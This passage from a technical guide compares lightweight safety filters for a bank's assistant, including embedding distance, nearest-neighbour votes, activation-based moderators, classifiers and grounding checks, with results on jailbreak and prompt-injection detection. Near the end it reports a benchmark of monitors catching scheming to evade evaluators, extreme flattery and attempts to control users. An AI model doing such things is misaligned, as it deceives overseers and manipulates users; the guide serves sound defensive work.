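This vector points in the same direction as the difference of means but is p times as long. With the earlier averages, a − v is (−0.05, 0.30). At p = 0.5 the difference is (−0.025, 0.15), but at the bank's rate of one violation in a thousand it is (−0.00005, 0.0003). Any accidental difference between the stored examples and the traffic would be far larger. In Kadadekar's data, the averages of the acceptable examples in two samples from the same collection differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between a and v.

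The experiments agree with the formula. When 29% to 57% of the unlabelled responses were violating, the score recovered part or most of the gain from labels. When only 5% were, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. With labels, the same number of violating responses (80 to 634, depending on the collection) raised it to between 0.571 and 0.791. The bank therefore needs labelled violating examples, but a few hundred may be enough to achieve most of the performance possible with this simple score.

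### How kNNGuard votes

A nearest-neighbour vote among acceptable and violating examples doesn't have the centroid's problem of direction. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes a guardrail that takes two such votes, one using a small encoder's embeddings and the other using an ordinary language model's activations. The operator supplies 50 acceptable and 50 violating prompts, and neither model needs training. The language model can be a small open one that runs separately, so a bank that rents its assistant can also use the method.

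*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes how the program puts an instruction to separate allowed inputs from forbidden ones in front of each text. It records the model's activations at the last token in nine layers, then standardises each number by subtracting the mean of the 100 examples and dividing by their standard deviation. In each layer, the 13 nearest examples are used for the distance-weighted vote described earlier. The program averages the nine votes, giving more weight to layers where the two groups of examples are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

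The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces a second risk score from its own 13 neighbours. The program treats the distance of each score from 0.5 as its confidence. If the activations give 0.90 and the embeddings 0.40, the confidences are 0.40 and 0.10. They differ by more than 0.1, so the final score is 0.90. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.35, the confidences are 0.20 and 0.15, and the program averages the scores with the confidences as weights:

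(0.20 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.35) ÷ (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.55.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary from the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, gives an average F1 of 87.4 over six test sets. Two Llama Nemotron guard models averaged 82.7 and 79.2, but only on the sets relevant to each, so the figures aren't fully comparable. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 and 455 for the guard models. Processing the 100 examples took 8 seconds. With 13,854 prompts, processing took 7 minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model took 7 hours.

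The average F1 was 87.4, but scores differed widely between tasks. They were between 95.3 and 99.3 on coding instructions, code outputs and medical prompts, where the task was to decide whether a text belonged to the application. The scores for general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to take over the model) must therefore average about 77. Apart from the code outputs, these results are for prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would judge finished answers.

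### Long texts

Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on longer inputs, using two language models with about 4 billion parameters each. One task was to find harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0. The other was to decide whether the passage in each HaluBench item supports the answer given to a question. All 100 stored examples for each task had at most 256 tokens, as in the original design. The table gives the ROC-AUC by input length, averaged over the two models.

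| Task | Score | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Activations only | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Harmful prompts | Combined | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Unsupported answers | Activations only | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Unsupported answers | Combined | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

The activations at the last token change systematically as a text gets longer, whatever its content. In one of the models, the average activations of new and stored texts with supported answers had a cosine similarity of 0.84 when the new texts were short, but 0.18 when they were 257 to 1,000 tokens long. A longer text is therefore far from all the stored examples, so a vote among them is not very informative.

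The encoder ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. In HaluBench the passage comes first, so the question fell entirely outside that limit in 61% to 66% of the medium inputs and all of the long ones. A single embedding or set of activations for thousands of tokens also dilutes the effect of one bad sentence.

The drop on HaluBench may overstate the effect of length. The short examples came from one of the benchmark's datasets, and the medium and long test items probably come mostly from others, so subject and style change along with length.

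Truncating the text reduced performance surprisingly little on the long harmful prompts, where the embeddings alone reached 0.785. The harmful subject runs through the whole of these prompts, and the first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally informative. An output filter can't rely on this, because an answer about pesticides could turn into a synthesis route several paragraphs in, and an encoder that stopped at 256 tokens would miss it.

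Ronchetti tried several repairs that require no training. The table shows their effect on harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Each of the last two rows adds a change to the setup in the row above.

| Arrangement | Activations only | Embeddings only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One set, half short and half long | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| A separate set of long examples for long inputs | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
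| With an encoder that reads the whole text | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| With a score for every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

A separate set of long examples works best of these for the combined score. It adds no delay and doesn't change results on short prompts, which the mixed set made slightly worse. The encoder that reads the whole text did worse than the one that stops at 256 tokens, presumably because of dilution. Scoring every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores helped the activations most.

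With suitable examples, the embeddings alone (0.894) did as well as the combined score (0.886). The language model added no measurable improvement over the small encoder in recognising harmful subjects in long prompts. The long examples and most of the test prompts came from the same collection, so an operator whose examples match the traffic less closely should expect lower scores.

### Unsupported answers

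The embeddings were no use for finding unsupported answers. Their ROC-AUC stayed between 0.46 and 0.56 at every length, including short inputs that the encoder read in full, and using an encoder that accepts 32,768 tokens didn't help. The language model's activations did much better on short inputs, and their ROC-AUC reached 0.853 on medium ones once the stored examples included longer texts. The model reads the passage and answer together, so its activations can reflect whether the two agree. On inputs over 1,000 tokens, none of the attempted fixes raised the activations' ROC-AUC above 0.607.

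This is a harsh test of embeddings because the vote compares a passage and its answer with other passages and their answers, whereas a source check like the one from Guardrails AI compares an answer with its own passage. Sinha (2025, *The Semantic Illusion*) tested this kind of source check with a score that combines the cosine distance from the answer to the nearest passage, an entailment score, and the share of words in the answer that resemble nothing in the source.

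Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that guarantees a chosen recall whatever the distribution of the scores. The program scores a few hundred answers known to be unsupported. With 595 such answers and a target recall of 95%, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. A new unsupported answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among these, so it has about a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold. The guarantee holds only if new unsupported answers resemble the ones that set the threshold, and it doesn't limit the false positive rate.

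| Answers tested | Unsupported answers flagged | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they belong to other questions, but a model's own wrong answers usually stay close to the source. On HaluEval, unsupported answers scored 0.332 on average and supported ones 0.302. Some unsupported answers scored so low that a threshold that flagged them also flagged every supported answer. Distance alone also had a false positive rate of 100%, and a much larger encoder from OpenAI didn't lower it. The 50% on WikiBio is based on at most about 20 supported texts, so it is very uncertain.

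Lowering the demanding 95% target didn't make the method work. When the combined score caught 80.6% of the unsupported answers in HaluEval, it flagged 90.2% of the supported ones, which is worse than flagging at random. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, caught 67% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the supported ones. Sinha estimates that the distance-based approach would wrongly flag about 78% at the same recall.

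The evidence suggests that a grounding check needs a model trained or instructed to compare an answer with its source. The failure isn't specific to embeddings, since a general entailment model also flagged 100% of the supported answers, and two such models together flagged 57%. Sinha concludes that only a model that reasons about the facts can do this task, but the results don't support such a broad claim. The trained checkers described earlier reached a balanced accuracy above 80% on claims from RAGTruth, and some of them write no reasoning.

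Sinha also expects distance to become less useful as models improve, because their mistakes will sound more plausible. In a manual review of 30 errors from each set, 73% of GPT-3's were invented biographical facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or inferences. This is weak evidence for a trend because it compares two old models on different tasks.

### Negation

Negation can also cause problems when a filter uses embedding distance to compare outputs with a deny list. Suppose a bank's deny list contains "You should put your savings into this fund". The filter should flag the paraphrase "Moving your savings into this fund is a good idea" and pass the warning "You should not put your savings into this fund". But the warning shares nearly all its words with the forbidden sentence, and an encoder may place it closer to that sentence than it places the paraphrase.

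Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this on general-purpose encoders. In one example, people rated the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The table shows the first headline's cosine similarity to its paraphrase and to its negation, for four of the nine encoders in the example.

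| Encoder | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them at the same distance. Any threshold that flagged the paraphrase would therefore also flag the negation.

Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and a program that negates the first sentence of each pair. Among the pairs rated most similar, the paraphrase was closer to the first sentence than the negation was in 77% of cases, so the headline is worse than typical. The negation was closer in 52% of pairs with roughly the same meaning and in 99% of pairs on different subjects. The encoders place a negated sentence about as close to the original as a loose paraphrase, so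 a deny list that catches loose paraphrases, as it needs to, will often catch negations too.

Cao's remedy keeps the encoder but reweights the numbers in each embedding. A program calculates how much each number adds to the similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase, then subtracts how much that number adds to the similarity between the sentence and its negation. Numbers with a high average difference over many examples get more weight. Cao reports significant improvements. The operator can keep the original weights for tasks where only the topic is relevant.

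Other researchers retrain the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trains a common sentence encoder to place a sentence farther from its negation than from its paraphrases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) starts from the same encoder and uses new training data. Cao warns that this kind of training may make an encoder worse at search and other tasks that depend on a text's subject. All three projects measure how well embeddings represent negation, but none tests a filter built on them, so the bank would have to do that itself with pairs of recommendations and warnings.

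### Modelling the spread of acceptable responses

Kadadekar limits the finding to cosine similarity with a centroid, the average of the acceptable examples' embeddings, and accepts the objection that this is the crudest way to build a filter from acceptable examples alone. Other one-class methods, which also learn from one kind of example, estimate the region where acceptable responses occur and how common they are in each part of it. Mahalanobis distance is a simple example.

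In the worked example, the second number averaged 0.10 for acceptable responses and −0.20 for violating ones. If its standard deviation among acceptable responses were 0.05, the violating average would be six standard deviations below the acceptable one. A method that takes the spread into account would flag most violating responses, even though they rank as safer by distance from the centroid. If the standard deviation were 0.30, the violating average would be one standard deviation below, and the method would miss many violating responses.

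These methods assume only that violating responses fall where acceptable ones are rare, which is a weaker assumption than that they are far from the centroid. Acceptable examples can't confirm this assumption either. It is doubtful when acceptable and violating responses are on the same subject, since even Kadadekar's linear classifier, which had labeled examples of both, only partly separated them. The filter may also flag an acceptable answer simply because it is new. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited by Kadadekar, found that distance from benign examples worked well against jailbreaks of models that read images, but argued that such designs reject too many unfamiliar but harmless inputs.

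An unusual response can still be worth a second look, which is how Sangfor uses distance.

### Storing only harmful prompts

A filter can also store only violating examples and measure how close a new text is to them. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes sense to describe only harmful prompts, because they form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary widely. Their method, LADE, filters prompts, not responses.

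LADE represents a prompt by the probabilities a model assigns to tokens that could begin its answer, rather than by an ordinary embedding. "Dark knowledge" is the information in these probabilities beyond the most likely token. To choose which tokens to use, the team gave a model 253 harmful prompts and 249 harmless prompts that look harmful, and selected the 500 tokens whose average probabilities differed most between the two groups. The probabilities of those tokens, scaled to add up to 1, represent each prompt as a list of 500 numbers. LADE computes the average distance from a new prompt to the five nearest stored harmful prompts and blocks the new prompt if that distance is below a threshold.

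LADE averaged 96.9% accuracy on ten sets of harmful prompts, jailbreaks and ordinary requests, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard and 85.2% for Llama Guard 4. It took 34 milliseconds per prompt, while WildGuard took 553 and Llama Guard 4 took 86. LADE did worse than WildGuard on plain harmful requests, but it caught 78% of the prompts from PAIR, a jailbreak method that rewrites a request until it works, while WildGuard caught 55%.

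This is good evidence that nearest-neighbour distance can work when the numbers it compares suit the task. It doesn't show that labels of one kind are enough, because LADE needs harmless prompts to select its 500 tokens. The choice of harmless prompts also affects accuracy. With the same harmful set, average accuracy across six models was 96.6% when the harmless prompts looked harmful, and between 93.1% and 94.2% when they were ordinary questions and instructions.

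LADE also relies on the model's refusal training. On Gemma-7B, its average accuracy was 68.4% before that training and 94.0% after it. Before the training, LADE caught none of the requests in AdvBench, one of the harmful sets. The bank's assistant has probably not been trained to refuse to recommend a fund, so its first-token probabilities may contain no sign of that violation. A rented model also may not return the 500 token probabilities LADE uses.

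The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. The team set it so that 90% of the stored harmful prompts fell within it, and average accuracy over six models was 96.6%. At 95%, accuracy fell to 91.9%, and at 99% to 77.7%. With Mistral, the standard setting led to 82 refusals out of 500 ordinary instructions, compared with 10 without a filter.

Ordinary embeddings of harmful prompts cluster much less reliably. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) measures how similar new prompts are to stored jailbreaks, in four languages and with three encoders. The ROC-AUC reached 0.99 on test sets of well-known jailbreak templates. On more varied collections of unsafe prompts, it was between 0.60 and 0.70, and recall fell with all three encoders when the false positive rate had to stay low. A bank that tests its deny list on rewordings of the listed sentences would see results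 like those for the templates, but the list could perform much worse on what its customers write.

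## Embedding distance and classifiers tested side by side

An operator with labelled examples can store their embeddings and measure distances to them, or train a small classifier on the same embeddings. In Kadadekar's tests on responses, a linear classifier beat both centroid scores with every encoder. Most other direct comparisons use prompts rather than responses, so they measure how well each method separates two kinds of text but don't show how well it would judge the bank's answers.

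### Seven classifiers on one encoder

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers to detect harmful prompts. All seven used the same embeddings, lists of 384 numbers from a small encoder called bge-small-en-v1.5. One classifier takes a vote among the five training examples nearest to the prompt, so it is a distance method. Another, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the 384 numbers. The other five each combine many decision trees, which sort prompts by a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers.

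The training data contained 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The table shows results on held-out prompts at a threshold of 0.25 and the mean time for the whole check on a modest graphics card.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | ROC-AUC | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting (trees) | 95.2% | 95.9% | 0.990 | 70 ms |
| LightGBM (trees) | 95.1% | 95.8% | 0.990 | 55 ms |
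| Logistic regression | 93.6% | 94.7% | 0.984 | 53 ms |
| XGBoost (trees) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 0.985 | 86 ms |
| Random forest (trees) | 93.0% | 95.2% | 0.984 | 194 ms |
| AdaBoost (trees) | 92.8% | 92.5% | 0.977 | 117 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 86.0% | 0.969 | 89 ms |

The nearest-neighbour vote had the highest precision but missed 14% of the harmful prompts, more than three times as many as the best classifier. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the vote also had the lowest ROC-AUC, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. If five neighbours count equally, the score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the operator has few thresholds to choose from.

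Measuring distance didn't save time either. The vote requires searching thousands of stored embeddings, while logistic regression needs only one weighted sum. For most of the classifiers, computing the embedding takes most of the time (35.3 milliseconds). Some prompts took much longer than the mean. With logistic regression, half took less than 41 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 325.

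Ahmed and colleagues summarise their results as a recall of 95.9% in 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. The recall is from HistGradientBoosting, but the 37.6 milliseconds is from LightGBM and leaves out the overheads included in the table. The Llama Guard 2 time comes from earlier work on other hardware. A small classifier is probably still several times faster, but these numbers don't give a reliable ratio.

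The accuracy figures also need some caution because all the harmless prompts came from one collection of ordinary instructions and all the harmful ones from other collections, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the source. The false positive rate is also unclear. HistGradientBoosting's precision and recall imply that it flagged about one harmless prompt in 20, but the team also reports that none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, far below the threshold.

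### Training the encoder as well

An operator can also change the embeddings so that distance depends on the policy. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) did this in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, an early attempt to replace large guard models with something much smaller. They started with DistilBERT, an encoder with 67 million parameters, and trained it on groups of three texts: an anchor A, a text P with the same label and a text N with a different label. In its basic form, the quantity that training reduces is

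loss = max(0, distance(A, P) − distance(A, N) + margin).

Suppose the anchor is the bank's forbidden sentence "You should put your savings into this fund". The paraphrase that recommends the fund is 0.6 from the anchor, and the warning against the fund is 0.2 from it. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.6 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.4. Training reduces the loss by moving the paraphrase closer to the anchor and the warning farther away, until the warning's distance exceeds the paraphrase's by at least the margin. A small neural network then classifies the new embeddings.

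The team tested this filter on 1,037 inputs from Aegis, NVIDIA's collection of labelled conversations, and reported an F1 of 89. That matched the score they list for WildGuard and beat the 85 for a version of Llama Guard trained on Aegis. However, they took the guard models' scores from earlier work and removed ambiguous and duplicate items from their own data, so the filter and the guard models weren't tested on exactly the same inputs.

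Accuracy rose from 83.9% with a fifth of the 8,637 training texts to 87.8% with all of them. The paper says the same method could filter responses, but it doesn't test that. It also says the method lacks the main convenience of a distance filter, which is that an operator can add a forbidden topic from a few examples.

Their filter took about 0.05 seconds per input, while two versions of Llama Guard took more than 160 seconds. That suggests a problem with the set-up, such as a model too large for the graphics card's memory. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) gives about 0.17 seconds per prompt for Llama Guard 2. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, WildGuard took about six times as long as Llama Guard 4 on the same card, although it is the smaller model. So a claim that a filter is many times faster than "a guard model" means little unless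 both ran on the same hardware.

### The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the most accurate distance method in these comparisons, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM). MLPM uses a language model's activations instead of ordinary embeddings, and it classifies prompts before the model answers them.

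To set it up, the operator runs labelled prompts through the model and records the activations at the last token of each prompt. For each layer, a program computes the centroid of the harmful prompts, the centroid of the harmless ones and a single covariance matrix, S, for both groups. For a new prompt, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to each centroid and converts the two distances into a risk score. The standard formula is

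z = (d_harmless² − d_harmful²) ÷ 2, and layer score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

A prompt at a distance of 3 from the harmless centroid and 2 from the harmful one has z = (9 − 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 and a score of 0.92. MLPM then takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores and converts it into a final score. Training sets many of the weights to zero, so only some layers affect the final score.

Each layer's score is also a linear classifier. Because both groups have the same S, the terms that contain the square of the new activations x cancel when we subtract one squared distance from the other. This leaves

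z = (v − a)ᵀ S⁻¹ x + a constant,

where v is the harmful centroid and a is the harmless one. The difference of means from the previous section uses the weights v − a, and MLPM multiplies these by S⁻¹. Suppose the centroids differ by 0.05 in the first number and by −0.30 in the second. If the standard deviations within each group are 0.05 and 0.30, and the numbers vary independently, the weights change from (0.05, −0.30) to (0.05 ÷ 0.05², −0.30 ÷ 0.30²), or (20, −3.3). The groups are one standard deviation apart in each number, so both numbers are equally informative, and the new weights give them equal influence. The difference of means would depend almost entirely on the second.

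Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured how much this correction helps. The table gives F1 averaged over eight sets of prompts, as a range across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, which ignores S.

| Distance | Last layer only | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 75.0–83.6 | 79.0–85.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2–89.4 | 86.0–90.2 |

Changing from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance raised F1 by an average of 8 points when only the last layer was used. Using several layers added less than 2 more. An operator who already uses two centroids should therefore try Mahalanobis distance before more complex methods, provided there are enough examples to estimate the covariance matrix S.

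The next table compares MLPM with guard models on the same prompts.

| Filter | Average F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2 (7B) | 90.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 |
| MLPM on Llama 3 (8B) | 88.3 |
| MLPM on Mistral (7B) | 87.6 |
| MLPM on Qwen3 (8B) | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 73.1 |

MLPM beat WildGuard on only one of the four models but came close on the others. It adds less than 0.001% to the model's computation because it uses activations the model already computes when it processes the prompt. It flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and general knowledge questions. About 1,000 labelled examples were enough for competitive results. Its lead over other methods that use activations is less certain. For OLMo2, the best rival is 2.8 points behind in one of the paper's tables and 0.8 behind in another.

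Training MLPM for Llama 3 on Aegis instead of its usual training set lowered its average F1 from 88.3 to 82.0. MLPM also depends on what the model has already learned about harm. Its average F1 was 4 to 10 points lower on versions of the four models without instruction training. Like LADE, it may therefore miss a forbidden fund recommendation.

In one test, the team measured how filtering prompts with MLPM affected the models' responses. The system returned a fixed refusal to every prompt that MLPM flagged, and WildGuard classified the responses to the rest. The share of harmful prompts that led to a violating response fell from 78% to 16% for Mistral and from 21% to 15% for OLMo2. The system refused about 6% of harmless prompts with each model. An output filter would therefore still have many violating responses to catch, even when used with a prompt filter about as accurate as WildGuard.

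### Off-topic prompts

Embedding distance should do better at keeping an assistant on topic than at other filtering tasks. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) compared several ways to detect off-topic prompts for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Each test item pairs a user's prompt with a system prompt, the developer's description of what the application is for. GPT-4o wrote all 17,201 pairs.

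| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the two prompts | 97% | 42% | 59 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours among six examples | 94% | 63% | 75 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 99% | 95% | 97 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 99% | 99% | 99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions | 95% | 99% | 97 | 0.99 |

The bi-encoder embeds the two prompts separately, and trained layers then compare the embeddings. The cross-encoder reads both prompts together. If half the test pairs are off topic, as in the full dataset, the precision and recall imply a false positive rate of 1.3% for cosine similarity and 1.0% for the bi-encoder. At these similar rates, the bi-encoder caught more than twice as many off-topic prompts as cosine similarity.

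Cosine similarity is at a disadvantage here because it compares a description of an assistant with a question to that assistant. "You answer questions about savings accounts" and "Can I take my money out early?" are on the same topic but share few words. Comparing prompts with other prompts raised recall from 42% to 63%, with only three on-topic and three off-topic examples. A bank that compares answers with 50 approved answers might do better, but the study doesn't test that.

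The trained models were also fast, at 27 milliseconds per pair for the bi-encoder and 31 for the cross-encoder. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples, so the models needed no data from real users. This could make the test too easy, but the cross-encoder still reached an F1 of 96 on pairs written by a large Llama model. Real customers may write less predictably than either model. The agency has since used the same approach to detect some unwanted outputs, including responses that reveal the system prompt.

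Chua and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without a filter, using only a system prompt that told it to refuse off-topic questions. Its F1 was 95, far above that of either distance method. The bank should try such a prompt before building a topic filter, then measure how many off-topic answers remain.

### A centroid and a classifier in two languages

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) compared a centroid filter with a trained classifier when examples are scarce. Their study concerns a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls. They had 86 on-topic questions and selected 86 off-topic ones. The centroid filter refused any question whose similarity to the average on-topic question was below a threshold, which they set using examples of both kinds. The classifier was a linear support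 vector machine, which places a boundary between the two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side.

All the training questions were in Japanese. The team then translated 34 off-topic questions into English and counted how many each filter refused.

| Encoder | Refused by the centroid filter | Refused by the support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | 34 | 34 |
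| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 27 | 33 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 34 | 33 |
| bge-m3 | 28 | 33 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 34 | 34 |

The support vector machine refused at least 33 with every encoder, while the centroid let six or seven through with two of them. But a filter that refused everything in English would get a perfect score on this test. This may have happened with Japanese BERT, which learned from Japanese text and has little basis for telling English questions apart. The paper doesn't report how many on-topic questions the filters refused in either language. A bank that repeats the experiment should translate acceptable answers as well as off-topic ones.

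The encoder with the best overall results also took about ten times as long as a small one on the team's laptop. In the studies that tested deliberate evasion, results varied so much with the disguise, the encoder and the threshold that neither embedding distance nor a trained classifier was consistently better.

### Unfamiliar violations in responses

A classifier learns from known violations, so embedding distance might help catch unknown ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on whole conversations, including the responses, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour, then measured how many examples of those kinds each guard caught.

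The distance score is the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation and the safe training conversations, computed from the guard model's activations. The team added it to the guard's score, using the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar violations. The table shows recall for a guard with 9 billion parameters when 1% of familiar safe conversations trigger a false alarm. In the three unfamiliar kinds listed, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are unusual.

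| Violating conversations | Guard alone | Guard and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar violations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Scheming (the model plans to get around its evaluators) | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average of all seven unfamiliar kinds | 38.8% | 44.8% |

Embedding distance improved recall for all seven kinds of response, though sometimes only slightly. For responses containing insecure code, recall rose from 0% to 1.8%. Using a larger guard model was a less efficient way to improve recall. In another family of models, the best combination of distance scores and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

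The disadvantage is that harmless conversations can be unfamiliar too. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with distance flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the safe reference set reduced this to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%, but someone has to notice the problem before they can fix it this way.

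### The methods compared

The table covers the types of filter described so far. The times come from different hardware and texts of different lengths, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Filter | Labels needed | To change the policy | Typical time | What a flag can show a reviewer | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists and stored texts | None | Edit the list or index | About 1 ms or less | The matching words | Paraphrases |
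| Embedding distance | Dozens to hundreds of examples, preferably of both kinds | Add or remove examples and retest the threshold | 35–90 ms with a local encoder, 100–500 ms with a hosted one | The nearest stored example | Changed details, violations unlike the examples |
| Small classifier on embeddings | Hundreds to thousands of examples of both kinds | Label new examples and retrain the classifier | About the same as distance | A category and a score | Violations unlike the training data, false statements |
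| Guard model with fixed categories | None for its own policy, often thousands for a new category | Retrain (16–24 hours for Sangfor's automated system) | 90–550 ms | A harm category | New categories, short violations in long texts |
| Guard model with a written policy | Only test examples | Edit the policy and retest | About 900 ms for Roblox's model, more with long reasoning | A category, sometimes with written reasons | Rules unlike those in its training |
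| Streaming classifier or probe | Thousands of labelled responses | Retrain, and train a new probe for each model | Under 10 ms per token for a classifier, a few per cent of generation time for a probe | The point where the score rose | Harm that becomes clear only later |
| Classifier with retrieved examples or rules | A labelled library or a written policy | Edit the library or policy | A search plus a guard model | The retrieved examples or rules | Cases where the search finds the wrong material |
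| Grounding check | None with a ready-made checker | Update the source documents | Up to about 500 ms for Google's service | The unsupported claim and the closest passage | One wrong detail in a mostly correct answer |

Embedding distance makes flags easier to review when the filter uses the nearest example. The reviewer can read that example beside the response, see at once whether the match makes sense, and delete or reword the example if it doesn't. A filter that uses a centroid lacks this advantage because a centroid is an average and corresponds to no actual text. A small classifier gives only a score, although the operator can look up the nearest training examples separately.

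### Where distance is a sound choice

Distance works best for keeping an assistant on topic. The bank can start with its approved answers and a few dozen off-topic ones to set the threshold, and add an example whenever a new subject comes up. Once it has several hundred answers of each kind, it should train a linear classifier on the same embeddings and compare the two methods. The results from Singapore suggest that a trained model will catch more off-topic text than distance at the same false positive rate. A language model could write many of the training examples.

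A small classifier is the better choice for detecting harmful content because it can learn which of the embedding's numbers separate acceptable from violating responses on the same subject. It adds only a few milliseconds to the time needed to compute the embedding. Distance to forbidden examples is useful for a violation the bank has just discovered, since staff can add the sentence to the examples immediately and retrain the classifier later. If neither method separates the bank's own acceptable and violating answers, the bank needs a guard model that classifies the text directly.

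For copied text, matching words is faster and more exact. Embedding distance could help find a paraphrase of the memo about branch closures, because the filter compares the answer with that passage. None of these studies measured how well this works, and an answer about the same branches could be close to the memo without revealing anything secret. A general classifier isn't much use for this task, because whether a passage is secret depends on the bank's documents, not on the kind of text it is.

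Neither method can replace a grounding check. A classifier that receives only the answer's embedding has no access to the bank's terms, and embedding distance is useful only for finding the passage to check the answer against.

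## Setting the threshold and testing the filter

A threshold from product documentation or a research paper may not suit the bank's filter and traffic. The bank should choose its own using labelled responses from its assistant, then measure the filter's errors on a separate labelled set.

### Labelling and splitting the responses

The bank starts with a random sample of its assistant's responses. Two people label each one under the written policy, without seeing the filter's score. If one response in a thousand violates the policy, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three violations, far too few to measure recall. The bank can add violating responses from complaints, past incidents and staff who try to provoke them. It would then be measuring recall on those kinds of violation, and recall may differ for the ones customers encounter.

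The bank then divides the responses into three groups. It uses the first to build the filter (as training data or a reference set), the second to choose the threshold (validation data) and the third to measure the result once (test data). Responses to the same prompt, to nearly identical prompts or from the same conversation belong in the same group. Otherwise the reference set may contain a near-copy of a test response, and the filter will perform better in the test than it would on new questions. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, similarly keeps the steps of one task together where possible.

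### Choosing the threshold

An error budget is the highest rate of false alarms, or of misses, that the operator will accept. Suppose the bank has 1,000 acceptable validation responses and a budget of 1% for false alarms. It sets its threshold at the eleventh-highest risk score among those responses and flags only scores above it. If there are no ties, that flags ten of the 1,000, or exactly 1%.

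The rate on new responses will probably be slightly higher. A new acceptable response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, which gives 1,001 possible positions. In 11 of them it scores above the eleventh highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 11 ÷ 1,001, or 1.10%. *CORA* uses a rule that allows for this:

(errors in the sample + 1) ÷ (sample size + 1) ≤ budget.

Nine false alarms give 10 ÷ 1,001, just under 1%, so the bank would flag only scores above the tenth highest.

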